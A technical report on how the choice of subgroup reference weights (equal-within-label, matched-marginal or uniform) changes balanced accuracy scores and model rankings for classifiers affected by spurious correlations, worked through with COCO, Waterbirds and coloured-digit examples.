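# How subgroup weights shape evaluation under spurious correlations

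## Spurious correlations, subgroups and balanced evaluation

A spurious correlation is an association between a label and another attribute that holds in one dataset but has no bearing on what the label means, so it may weaken or vanish in new data. Classifiers, which assign labels, often come to depend on these correlations. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a tennis racket detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with annotated objects. The detector finds 86.6% of rackets when a person is in the picture and 41.2% when nobody is. All of its false alarms occur in pictures with people. Removing the people from photographs that contained both a racket and a person changed the detector's answer 63% of the time, although the racket was still there.

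The COCO photographs show how this could happen. About 3% contain a racket and 54% contain a person, but 99% of those with a racket also contain a person. Seeing a person therefore helps predict a racket in COCO, but it would be a poor predictor in photographs taken in a sports shop.

This report calls the label to be predicted Main (here, the racket) and the attribute that accompanies it Spurious (here, the person). Both are binary. A correlation between the two in the data does not guarantee that a model will use it. Plumb and colleagues built training sets from 13 pairs of COCO objects and varied the strength of the correlation. For 5 of the pairs, the models lost little or no accuracy on balanced data even as the correlation became almost perfect. A model can also rely on Spurious when there is almost no correlation. Toothbrushes and people are practically uncorrelated in COCO, yet removing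 the people from toothbrush pictures often changes the toothbrush detector's prediction. An evaluator therefore has to look at a model's errors as well as the data to learn whether the model relies on Spurious.

### Subgroup accuracies and their weighted average

Main and Spurious divide any test set into four subgroups. For the racket detector, Both contains the images with a racket and a person, Just Main those with only a racket, Just Spurious those with only a person, and Neither the rest. Subgroup accuracy is the share of a subgroup's images that a model classifies correctly. The racket detector's accuracy is 86.6% on Both, 41.2% on Just Main, 99.5% on Just Spurious and 100% on Neither.

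Average accuracy is a weighted sum of these four numbers. With A for a subgroup's accuracy and w for its share of the test set,

Score = w(Both)·A(Both) + w(Just Main)·A(Just Main) + w(Just Spurious)·A(Just Spurious) + w(Neither)·A(Neither).

The identity is exact, and it shows how a high average can hide failure on a small subgroup. From the rates above, Just Main makes up roughly 0.03% of COCO, Both about 3%, Just Spurious 51% and Neither 46%. With these shares, the racket detector scores 99.3% on average. A detector that missed every racket without a person would score only about 0.01 percentage points lower.

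The evaluator can weight the subgroups differently from their shares in the test set. Once the four subgroup accuracies are known, any four weights that sum to one, called the reference weights, give a score without rerunning the model. This score estimates how well the model would do on data with those subgroup proportions, provided that the kinds of images within each subgroup stay the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this condition in its definitions, which describe the training data and the data the model is later applied to as mixtures of the same subgroup distributions in different proportions.

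Waterbirds, a standard test for spurious correlations, illustrates the method. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough examples for a stable estimate. For their headline average, however, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the accuracy on each subgroup by its share of the training data, which gave a different number than a plain average over the test images would have.

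### Re-weighting by wanted over observed share

An evaluator can compute the new score by weighting each test image by the desired share of its subgroup divided by the observed share. Plumb and colleagues use a small example of 200 images, half with Main and half with Spurious, in which both are present or both are absent in 90% of the images. The table shows those counts re-weighted so that each subgroup makes up a quarter of the total, alongside the racket detector's accuracies for illustration.

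| Subgroup | Images | Observed share | Wanted share | Weight per image | Re-weighted count | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 50 | 86.6 |
| Just Main | 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 50 | 41.2 |
| Just Spurious | 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Neither | 90 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 50 | 100 |

The score is 91.0% with the observed shares and 81.8% with the wanted shares. Nearly all of the drop comes from Just Main, whose share rises from 5% to 25%.

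The re-weighted score is sensitive to single images in small subgroups. If one of the ten Just Main images changes from right to wrong, the score drops by 2.5 points, compared with less than 0.3 for one of the ninety images in Both. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) apply the same kind of ratio to training examples in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* and note that re-weighting typically brings high variance. They also have to assume overlap, meaning that every combination of label and attribute with a positive wanted share occurs in the observed data. An empty subgroup has no accuracy to average, and its ratio would require dividing by zero.

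Empty and nearly empty subgroups are a practical problem. Among the datasets that Yang and colleagues compare, the smallest subgroup has 56 training examples in Waterbirds and none in NICO++, a collection of images in varied contexts. Plumb and colleagues searched Google Images for extra pictures until every subgroup had at least 30 for evaluation. With 30 images and an accuracy near 41%, the standard error is still about 9 percentage points. They also used a set of skin-lesion photographs in which brightly coloured stickers are the spurious attribute. They did not have enough malignant lesions with stickers, so they used artificially altered images and warned that this might have influenced some of the results.

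### Why evaluators ask for independence

The original distribution weights each subgroup by its share of the data as collected. It is the natural first choice, but a model can score well under it by relying on the spurious correlation that the evaluator wants to detect. In the 200-image example, a rule that ignored rackets and answered "racket" whenever it found a person would be right 90% of the time.

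An evaluation can also reverse the correlation, so that Main usually appears without Spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) does this with a task of telling low handwritten digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each image's colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training produced a model with 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A model of the same kind, trained and tested on grey images, scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

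The reversed test clearly exposes reliance on colour, but it can be gamed. A rule that read the colours backwards would score 90% on that test set, well above the best score possible from the digits alone, without having learned anything about digits. Something similar happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images in which the answers common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) found that many published methods exploited the inversion, some by design and some inadvertently. They then built baselines of no practical use, including one that draws its answers at random, and some of these beat the best published methods on certain types of question.

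Independence lies between the two extremes. If Main is equally common among images with and without Spurious, then Spurious does not help predict Main. In the digit task, colour would agree with the label half the time. A model that used only colour would score 50%, whichever way it matched colours to labels, while one that read the digits could still score up to 75%. Plumb and colleagues stop at independence because going further would directly penalise reliance on Spurious. Makar and colleagues argue for independence theoretically. They assume that label and attribute are correlated without either causing the other, and that the image contains all the features through which the label affects it. Under independence, the best possible predictor then uses only those features, and its expected loss stays the same however the correlation later changes, as long as the label's overall rate does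 not change.

### The two rates that independence leaves open

In this report, a balanced distribution is any set of reference weights under which Main and Spurious are independent. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) represents a distribution as a vector of subgroup probabilities. The four probabilities must sum to one, which leaves three free parameters. Independence also requires the product of the probabilities of Both and Neither to equal the product of the probabilities of Just Main and Just Spurious, which leaves two. A convenient choice for these two is π, the rate of Main, and λ, the rate of Spurious.

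| | Spurious present | Spurious absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main present | Both: πλ | Just Main: π(1−λ) | π |
| Main absent | Just Spurious: (1−π)λ | Neither: (1−π)(1−λ) | 1−π |
| Total | λ | 1−λ | 1 |

The argument for independence does not determine the rate of Main or Spurious. This is easy to miss in the 200-image example, where each occurs in half of the images and a quarter for every subgroup looks like the obvious choice. In COCO, rackets are rare and people are common, so no choice is obvious, and evaluators have made different ones.

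How much the settlement matters depends on how differently a model performs with and without Spurious. Plumb and colleagues measure this with two differences:

- Recall gap = accuracy on Both − accuracy on Just Main. For the racket detector, 86.6 − 41.2 = 45.4 points.
- Hallucination gap = accuracy on Neither − accuracy on Just Spurious. For the racket detector, 100 − 99.5 = 0.5 points.

Both gaps are positive when the model uses Spurious as a sign of Main, and they tend to be negative when it uses Spurious as a sign that Main is absent. For example, a tie detector might use a cat as a sign that there is no tie, because cats and ties seldom appear in the same photograph.

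Half a point matters here because pictures with a person and no racket are so numerous. Plumb and colleagues found that Just Spurious accounts for roughly 40% of the detector's errors on the original distribution. In other systems, the failure rate itself is also large. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) tests a vision-language model on images that show an object's usual surroundings without the object. Before any correction, the model reports the missing object in 56% to 65% of these images, so its accuracy on Just Spurious is only 35% to 44%.

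In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) apply the same two measures to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words. They sort images into the same four subsets and ask a model whether the object is present. Their gap in "perception accuracy" is the recall gap. Their second gap, the rate of false "yes" answers with the spurious cue minus the rate without it, equals the hallucination gap, because accuracy on images without the object is one minus the rate of false "yes" answers. On COCO objects, the perception accuracy of OpenAI's small 2024 model GPT-4o-mini fell from 88.0% with the cue to 67.6% without it, and false "yes" answers were 26 times as frequent with the cue. For each object, though, Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the widest gap among many candidates, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a typical cue.

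The gaps and the two rates fit into one formula. Among images with Main, a share λ also has Spurious, so the average accuracy there is that of Just Main plus λ times the recall gap. Among images without Main it is the accuracy on Neither minus λ times the hallucination gap. Weighting the two parts by π and 1−π gives

Score = π·A(Just Main) + (1−π)·A(Neither) + λ·[π·(recall gap) − (1−π)·(hallucination gap)].

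If both gaps are zero, the score does not depend on λ, so every balanced distribution with the same π gives the same score. This agrees with *Beyond Invariance* (2022), which shows that when a model's predictions are independent of the attribute among examples with the same label, its expected loss does not change with the correlation, as long as the label rate is fixed. But a score that does not change with λ does not prove that the model ignores the spurious attribute. In the digit task, a rule that uses only colour has two gaps of 100 points each, which cancel when π is 0.5, so it scores 50% for every λ.

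At π = 0.5, the racket detector's gaps are far from cancelling, and its score is 70.6 + 22.45λ. That gives 72.8% if people appear in a tenth of the reference images and 90.8% if they appear in nine tenths, although Main and Spurious are independent in both cases. At COCO's rate of rackets, π = 0.03, raising λ from 0 to 1 changes the score by less than one point, from 98.2% to 99.1%, because 97% of the weight is on images without a racket.

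## Three sets of reference weights and the subgroups they favour

Under independence, the evaluator can still choose π, the rate of Main, and λ, the rate of Spurious. Three choices recur in the literature. They differ in how much of the original data they leave unchanged, and on an unbalanced dataset they can put most of the weight on different subgroups.

### The three definitions

Equal-within-label weights keep π, the rate of Main, as it is in the data and set λ to 0.5. Plumb and colleagues use these weights. The rate of Main affects how well a model does on images with Main relative to images without it, but it does not reward the model for using Spurious. They therefore leave it unchanged, which keeps the balanced distribution as similar as possible to the original. Setting λ to 0.5 makes images with and without Spurious equally important. For the racket detector, half of the racket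 pictures and half of the other pictures would then contain a person, while rackets would still appear in 3% of all pictures.

Matched-marginal weights keep both rates as they are in the data and remove only the dependence between them. Makar and colleagues call the result the unconfounded distribution. They write Y for the label and V for the attribute, and give each example the weight

u(y,v) = P(Y=y)·P(V=v) / P(Y=y, V=v).

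This is again a subgroup's wanted share divided by its observed share, with independence at the original rates as the wanted state.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, define the same reference but call it the nuisance-randomized distribution. They call the spurious attribute a nuisance, written z, and weight each example by p(y)/p(y|z). Multiplying the numerator and denominator by p(z) gives the formula of Makar and colleagues.

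Puli and colleagues add in a footnote that other rates for the nuisance would also make it independent of the label, and that their results hold for any rates that give every value of the nuisance a nonzero probability. Those results concern predictors built to avoid the nuisance. The score of a model that relies on Spurious can change a lot with λ, as the racket detector's did.

In their nuisance-randomized distribution, each background is as common as it was in training and equally likely for cows and penguins. If 80% of the training photographs show grass, then 80% of the cows and 80% of the penguins appear on grass. They write informally that cows and penguins have equal chances of appearing on grass or snow, which is easy to misread as half grass and half snow.

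Uniform subgroup weights give each of the four subgroups a weight of one quarter, which also changes the rate of Main. Sagawa and colleagues target these weights when training one of their baselines, by weighting each subgroup by the inverse of its frequency. Yang and colleagues use uniform weights for evaluation.

| Reference weights | π | λ | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
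| Equal-within-label | as in the data | 0.5 | π/2 | π/2 | (1−π)/2 | (1−π)/2 |
| Matched-marginal | as in the data | as in the data | πλ | π(1−λ) | (1−π)λ | (1−π)(1−λ) |
| Uniform subgroup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Yang and colleagues' classification of dataset shifts helps to explain how the three sets of weights are related. Besides spurious correlations, they describe attribute imbalance, where one value of the attribute is much rarer than another in training but equally common in the test set, and class imbalance, where the same is true of the labels. Matched-marginal weights correct only the spurious correlation, equal-within-label weights also correct the attribute imbalance, and uniform weights correct all three.

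The choice of reference therefore matters only when the data have these imbalances. Matched-marginal and equal-within-label weights are identical if Spurious occurs in half of the data, and equal-within-label and uniform weights are identical if Main does. Both conditions hold in the 200-image example, so all three references give each subgroup a quarter of the weight. The same is true of the controlled training sets that Plumb and colleagues sampled from COCO, in which they fixed both rates at 0.5. The three references also coincide in the experiments in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, which use two attributes and a label, and therefore eight subgroups. The unbiased test distribution gives each of the eight an equal share, but the label and the spurious attribute each already had a rate of 0.5 in the training data. Experiments of this kind cannot show what difference the choice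 of reference makes.

On the full COCO data, the racket detector scores 98.7% with either equal-within-label or matched-marginal weights, but 81.8% with uniform weights. The first two agree because people appear in about half of COCO. The uniform score is lower because uniform weighting raises the weight of Just Main, the detector's weakest subgroup, from about 1.5% to 25%.

### Names that cover more than one set of weights

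"Equal weighting" could mean either equal-within-label or uniform weights. Both give equal weight to images with and without Spurious, but only uniform weights also give equal weight to the two labels. For rackets, the weight of Just Main differs by a factor of about 17 between the two schemes.

The term "adjusted accuracy" can also be confusing. Yang and colleagues define it as average accuracy on a dataset in which all groups are the same size, so every subgroup has equal weight. Sagawa and colleagues also have a column headed "Adjusted" under average accuracy, but there the word describes how they trained the model. They added a term to each subgroup's training loss, equal to a constant divided by the square root of the subgroup's size, so that training would concentrate on the small subgroups. On Waterbirds this raised the accuracy on the worst subgroup from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered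 the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. Both averages weight subgroups by their training shares, so waterbirds on land, the rarest combination, have a weight of about 1%. In adjusted accuracy as Yang and colleagues define it, their weight would be 25%.

"Balanced accuracy" also has two meanings. Plumb and colleagues use it to mean accuracy on their balanced distribution. Yang and colleagues use it to mean the average of the model's recall on each class, which is the share of that class's examples that the model classifies correctly. Averaging over classes sets π to 0.5 but leaves Spurious as common within each class as it was in the test data, so the spurious correlation remains. On COCO, nearly all racket pictures would still contain a person, and the racket detector would score 92.9%, which is 11 points above its score with uniform weights, even though both measures weight the two labels equally.

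### The fork and the dining table

Plumb and colleagues explain in Appendix C.1 that they did not use matched-marginal weights because matching can change which subgroups matter most. Their example is a fork detector for which the spurious object is a dining table. They concede that matching may seem the intuitive choice, since the main statistical difference from the original distribution would be that Main and Spurious were independent.

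Forks appear in 3% of COCO images and dining tables in 10%, but 76% of the images with a fork also contain a dining table. These three rates determine all four subgroup shares. Both is 0.03 × 0.76, or 2.28% of the data, and Just Main is the rest of the 3% with a fork, or 0.72%. Just Spurious is the 10% with a dining table minus the 2.28% in Both, or 7.72%. The table below shows these shares and the weights that follow from each reference.

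| | Original (%) | Matched-marginal (%) | Equal-within-label (%) | Uniform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.28 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 25 |
| Just Main | 0.72 | 2.70 | 1.50 | 25 |
| Just Spurious | 7.72 | 9.70 | 48.50 | 25 |
| Neither | 89.28 | 87.30 | 48.50 | 25 |
| Both : Just Main | 3.2 : 1 | 1 : 9 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Neither : Just Spurious | 11.6 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

In the original data, forks on tables outnumber forks without tables by about three to one. Under matching, only a tenth of the forks are on tables, because only a tenth of all images contain a table, so forks without tables outweigh forks on tables by nine to one. Plumb and colleagues object both that matching reverses which subgroup matters more and that it widens the gap between them from a factor of three to a factor of nine.

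The weights on single images show how strong the correction is. The formula of Makar and colleagues gives a fork image without a table a weight of 0.027/0.0072 = 3.75 and a fork image with a table a weight of 0.003/0.0228 = 0.13. One fork image without a table therefore counts as much as 28 with a table, compared with about three under equal-within-label weights.

Plumb and colleagues call 0.5 the more conservative choice unless domain knowledge justifies a shift as dramatic as the one to 1:9. Equal weights can never make the lighter of two subgroups the heavier one, because both get the same weight.

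### When matching flips the importance of two subgroups

An importance flip is a change of weights that makes the lighter of two subgroups with the same label the heavier one. Among images with Main, the original ratio of Both to Just Main is

P(Spurious | Main) : 1 − P(Spurious | Main).

Matching replaces the rate of Spurious among Main images with its rate in the whole dataset, so the ratio becomes

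P(Spurious) : 1 − P(Spurious).

The Both subgroup has the larger weight in the first ratio when P(Spurious | Main) is above 0.5, and in the second when P(Spurious) is above 0.5. Matching therefore changes which subgroup has the larger weight exactly when 0.5 lies between P(Spurious) and P(Spurious | Main). This happens for the fork detector, where P(Spurious) is 0.10 and P(Spurious | Main) is 0.76.

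Plumb and colleagues found 29 pairs of objects in COCO for which removing the spurious object often changed the detector's answer, and give the rates for nine of them. The next table applies the rule to those nine pairs. Its last two columns give the total variation distance between each set of reference weights and the original distribution, meaning the share of the total weight that must move between subgroups to turn one into the other.

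| Main, Spurious | P(Spurious given Main) | P(Spurious) | Flip among Main images? | Distance, matched-marginal | Distance, equal-within-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, cat | 0.01 | 0.04 | No | under 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Toothbrush, person | 0.54 | 0.54 | No | under 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Bird, sheep | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | under 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Frisbee, person | 0.83 | 0.54 | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Tie, person | 0.95 | 0.54 | No | 0.02 | 0.04 |
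| Tennis racket, person | 0.99 | 0.54 | No | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Dog, sheep | 0.03 | 0.01 | No | under 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Frisbee, dog | 0.24 | 0.04 | No | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Fork, dining table | 0.76 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Only the fork and dining table pair flips. Plumb and colleagues chose the nine pairs to show variety, so one in nine is not an estimate of how often flips occur. But the case in the appendix is unusual even among the pairs they printed.

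The strength of the correlation does not determine whether there is a flip. Rackets almost never appear without a person, yet the two references give racket pictures nearly the same weights. Matching splits their weight 54:46 between pictures with and without a person, and equal-within-label weights split it 50:50. There is no flip because people appear in slightly more than half of COCO. If they appeared in 45% of it, matching would split the weight 45:55. That would count as a flip under the rule, but an evaluator would hardly notice the difference.

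Matching can also change the weights a lot without changing which subgroup is heavier. A quarter of the frisbee pictures contain a dog, so Just Main outweighs Both by about three to one in the data. Only 4% of all images contain a dog, so matching raises the ratio to 24 to one, which leaves the pictures with both a frisbee and a dog very little weight. For this pair, matching has only the second of the two effects that Plumb and colleagues describe.

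The same rule holds for images without Main, with P(Spurious | not Main) in place of P(Spurious | Main). The overall rate of Spurious is a weighted average of the two,

P(Spurious) = π·P(Spurious | Main) + (1−π)·P(Spurious | not Main),

so it always lies between them. If both conditional rates are on the same side of 0.5, the overall rate is on that side too and matching flips nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the overall rate falls on the side of one of them, and matching flips the subgroups of the other label. The only exception is an overall rate of exactly 0.5, which produces ties. Matching therefore never flips both labels, and it always flips one when Spurious accompanies most examples of one label and few examples of the other, unless Spurious is present in exactly half of the data.

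The flip usually affects the rarer label, because the overall rate is closer to the conditional rate for the more common label. For example, dining tables appear in 76% of the images with a fork and 8% of the images without one, and the overall rate of 10% is close to the 8%.

### Images without Main

The argument in the appendix compares Both with Just Main, which together make up only 3% of the fork data. For the other 97%, the comparison between the two references reverses. Matching barely changes the weights there, raising Just Spurious from 7.7% of all the data to 9.7%. Equal-within-label weights raise it to 48.5%, as if half of the pictures without a fork showed a dining table.

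This affects which improvements raise the score most. Suppose a new training method raises the fork detector's accuracy on tables without forks by 10 points. The score rises by 1.0 point with matched-marginal weights and by 4.9 with equal-within-label weights. If the method instead raises accuracy on forks without tables by 10 points, the score rises by 0.27 points with matched-marginal weights and by 0.15 with equal-within-label weights. Plumb and colleagues defend their choice of weights by its effect on images with forks, but when an object is rare, that choice changes average accuracy mainly through images without the object.

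They had the same problem when they made training data. Their method, SPIRE, removes an object from an image or inserts one, and adds these edited images to the training data until Main and Spurious are independent. When Main is rare, they drop both parts of their definition for the training data. Keeping π would require many more edited images without Main than with it, so the model might learn to treat signs of editing as evidence that Main is absent. Setting λ to 0.5 among images without Main could require at least 100 edited images for every original one in Just Spurious.

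SPIRE instead adds equal numbers of images to Just Main and Just Spurious when the correlation is positive, and stops when the two objects are independent. Solving its equation with the fork figures gives a training set in which 11% of the images contain a fork and 17% contain a dining table. This distribution is also balanced, but it matches none of the three references. Re-weighting a test set is easier because it needs no new images, and an image of a table without a fork just counts 6.3 times.

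Total variation distance takes all four subgroups into account. For forks, the distance from the original distribution is 0.04 for matched-marginal weights, 0.42 for equal-within-label weights and 0.64 for uniform weights. Matching keeps the rates of Main and Spurious fixed, so if Both loses weight, Neither loses the same amount, and Just Main and Just Spurious each gain that amount. Each weight moves by π times the difference between P(Spurious | Main) and P(Spurious), which for forks is 0.03 × 0.66, or about 0.02. The total variation distance is twice that. Matching therefore moves little weight when Main is rare, however strong the correlation is.

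Matching is closer than equal-within-label weighting in all nine pairs, but it would not be in every dataset. If Main was rare and Spurious occurred in exactly half of the images without Main, equal-within-label weighting would not change the weights of those images, while matching would change them slightly.

By another common measure, matching is always the closest. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. From the original distribution to any balanced distribution, it is a sum of three parts:

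divergence = mutual information of Main and Spurious + divergence between the old and new rates of Main + divergence between the old and new rates of Spurious.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one of the two reveals about the other, and Yang and colleagues use it as one measure of how strong a dataset's spurious correlation is. It depends only on the original data, so the choice of reference cannot reduce it. The other two parts are never negative, and both are zero only if the rates do not change. For forks, the total in natural logarithms is 0.04 with matching and 0.41 with equal-within-label weights.

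Either choice can thus be called conservative. Equal-within-label weights never reverse the order of subgroups with the same label, while matched-marginal weights change the joint distribution no more than independence requires, as measured by this divergence. In the fork example, equal-within-label weights preserve the order of two subgroups that hold 3% of the data, but they move 42% of the weight.

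### Waterbirds under each reference

Waterbirds is a benchmark of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Here Main is a waterbird and Spurious is a water background. In the training data, 23.2% of the birds are waterbirds and 25.9% of the backgrounds are water, so the rates are less extreme than in COCO. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of images in each subgroup, and the table adds the three sets of reference weights, computed from the training data.

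| Subgroup | Training images | Training share (%) | Test images | Test share (%) | Matched-marginal (%) | Equal-within-label (%) | Uniform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (waterbird on water) | 1,057 | 22.0 | 642 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 25 |
| Just Main (waterbird on land) | 56 | 1.2 | 642 | 11.1 | 17.2 | 11.6 | 25 |
| Just Spurious (landbird on water) | 184 | 3.8 | 2,255 | 38.9 | 19.9 | 38.4 | 25 |
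| Neither (landbird on land) | 3,498 | 73.0 | 2,255 | 38.9 | 56.9 | 38.4 | 25 |

In the training data, waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by 19:1, and landbirds on land outnumber landbirds on water by the same ratio. Matching gives both labels the same ratio of land to water, 2.9:1, so the order of the two backgrounds has to reverse for one label. It reverses for waterbirds, the rarer label, where birds on land now weigh 2.9 times as much as birds on water. Landbirds keep their order, but their ratio of land to water falls from 19:1 to 2.9:1.

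Matching is again closer to the training data than equal-within-label weights (a total variation distance of 0.32 versus 0.45), but by less than for forks. Waterbirds are common enough, and the correlation is strong enough within both labels, that reaching any balanced distribution with the same share of waterbirds requires moving a lot of weight.

The test shares are almost the same as the equal-within-label weights. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds but not the two kinds of bird, so the test set keeps roughly the original share of waterbirds. The fraction of test images classified correctly is therefore an accuracy under equal-within-label weights, except that the share of waterbirds differs by one percentage point.

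Later descriptions of the test set are often less precise. Each landbird subgroup has 3.5 times as many test images as each waterbird subgroup, but *AIM* (2025) describes an equal distribution across the four groups, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) calls the test set balanced across all combinations of bird and background. A reader would infer uniform weights from either description. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) correctly describes the test set as having equal numbers for each group within each class.

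"As in the data" is ambiguous here too, because the spurious attribute, background, has different rates in the training and test sets. Half of the test images have a water background. In the test set, label and background are already independent, so the matching formula would set every weight u(y,v) to one and leave the test shares unchanged. Those shares are close to the equal-within-label weights and have no flip. To get the matched-marginal weights in the table, the evaluator has to take both the label and background rates from the training data.

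Published work on Waterbirds computes average accuracy in more than one way. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* weights subgroups by their training shares, as Sagawa and colleagues did. *DRoP* (2024), which studies how to discard training data without harming small subgroups, reports both an average weighted by training shares, for comparison with earlier methods, and the plain fraction of test images classified correctly. Only the training-weighted average reflects the spurious correlation, because the test images come from a balanced distribution.

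Balanced accuracy and adjusted accuracy, two of the measures that Yang and colleagues define, are equal on the Waterbirds test set. Each class is split equally between the backgrounds, so a model's recall on waterbirds is the plain average of its accuracies on the two waterbird subgroups, and likewise for landbirds. Balanced accuracy averages the two recalls, so it gives each subgroup a weight of a quarter, as adjusted accuracy does. The two measures would differ by 11 points for the racket detector on COCO.

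How much a failure on the rarest combination lowers average accuracy depends on the reference weights. With ordinary training, one of Sagawa and colleagues' models averaged 97.3% under the training shares but classified only 60.0% of its worst subgroup correctly. A model that classified 60% of the waterbirds on land correctly and made no other mistakes would score 99.5% with the training shares, 95.4% with equal-within-label weights, 93.1% with matched-marginal weights and 90.0% with uniform weights. If the same failure occurred on landbirds on water instead, the order would change, with scores of 84.6% with equal-within-label weights, 90.0% with uniform weights and 92.1% with matched-marginal weights.

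## When the choice of weights reverses a ranking

Evaluators often use balanced scores to compare models. A ranking reversal happens when a change in the reference weights makes two models change places, although their subgroup accuracies stay the same. Neither score is wrong, because each set of weights describes a different mixture of images, and one model can be better than another on one mixture and worse on a different one. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026), which re-weights groups hidden inside a class, treats new weights as a change of estimand, the quantity that a score estimates.

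### One straight line per model

Sorted by label, the score formula is

Score = π·[A(Just Main) + λ·(recall gap)] + (1−π)·[A(Neither) − λ·(hallucination gap)].

The first bracket is the model's recall, its accuracy on images with Main. The second is its accuracy on images without Main. Equal-within-label and matched-marginal weights have the same π and differ only in λ. For a fixed π, the score is a straight line in λ, with

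slope = π·(recall gap) − (1−π)·(hallucination gap).

Each model's score is a straight line in λ, so two models change places at most once as λ rises from 0 to 1, and never if their slopes are equal. If two models have the same order under matched-marginal and equal-within-label weights, they therefore keep that order for every λ in between. This applies to every pair of models, so if both sets of weights give the same full ranking, every λ in between does too.

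The slope is a poor measure of how much a model relies on Spurious, because the two gaps enter it with opposite signs and can cancel. For the racket detector, this happens when rackets appear in 1.1% of the images, which is 0.5/(45.4 + 0.5). The detector's score then doesn't depend on how common people are, although it still misses most rackets that appear without a person.

### Two fork detectors

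Two invented fork detectors, A and B, both rely on dining tables to some extent. They are equally accurate on images of dining tables without forks and on images with neither object, so they differ only in recall. The table shows their recall at four rates of dining tables among the fork images. The rate of 0.10 comes from matched-marginal weights, 0.50 from equal-within-label weights and 0.76 from the original COCO data.

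| | Both (%) | Just Main (%) | Recall gap | Recall at 0.10 (%) | Recall at 0.40 (%) | Recall at 0.50 (%) | Recall at 0.76 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| Detector B | 75 | 50 | 25 | 52.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 69.0 |

The lines are 40 + 50λ for A and 50 + 25λ for B, and they cross at λ = 0.4. A ranks above B under equal-within-label weights but below it under matched-marginal weights.

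Replacing A with B costs 15 points on forks with tables and gains 10 points on forks without them. The exchange pays off only if forks without tables have more than 1.5 times the weight of forks with tables. Under equal-within-label weights the two have the same weight, so it does not pay. Under matching, forks without tables weigh nine times as much, and it does. In general, if one model leads by a on Both and the other by b on Just Main, their recall is equal at

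λ = b/(a + b).

Detector B's recall gap is half of A's, but B ranks second under equal-within-label weights. Plumb and colleagues explain that reducing reliance on Spurious generally trades accuracy where Spurious helps for accuracy elsewhere. The balanced score depends on the size of the loss and the gain, so a smaller gap does not guarantee a higher score.

Matching ranks the less reliant detector first here because tables are rare. If the spurious object were a person, matching would set λ to 0.54, because people appear in 54% of COCO. A pair of detectors with the same four accuracies would then rank in the same order under both references, with the more reliant one first.

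Confidence in the order should depend partly on how far the weights are from the crossing. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) calls a ranking robust when nearby weights give the same order. In its example with two criteria, three candidates keep the same order under weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.7 and 0.3, but the top two swap under weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For the fork detectors, the crossing is 0.1 away from the equal-within-label value of λ and 0.3 away from the matched-marginal value, so B's lead under matching is the more robust of the two results.

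The crossing is an estimate. Suppose each of the two fork subgroups has 30 test images, the minimum in Plumb and colleagues' evaluation. Detector B classifies 15 of the forks without tables correctly. If it classified 17 correctly, the crossing would move from 0.40 to 0.53, and B would lead under both references. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference in recall is about 8 points at λ = 0.5 and about 12 at λ = 0.1, which is more than either lead. Testing both detectors on the same images usually reduces this error, because they tend to misclassify the same images.

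### A reversal caused by the rate of Main

Models can also change places when λ plays no part. Suppose that detector C classifies 60% of the images with Main and 95% of those without it correctly, whether or not Spurious is present. Detector D scores 75% and 90%. Both gaps are zero for both detectors, so their scores depend only on π:

Score of C = 95 − 35π, and score of D = 90 − 15π.

C and D score the same at π = 0.25. With uniform subgroup weights, π is 0.5 and D leads 82.5% to 77.5%. When π is 0.03, the rate of forks or rackets in COCO, C leads 94.0% to 89.6% under both equal-within-label and matched-marginal weights.

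C and D could even be the same detector with two settings. Most classifiers compute a number for each image and output "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the objects and causes more false alarms, which is how D differs from C. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common the object is and how serious a missed object is compared with a false alarm, not on any spurious correlation.

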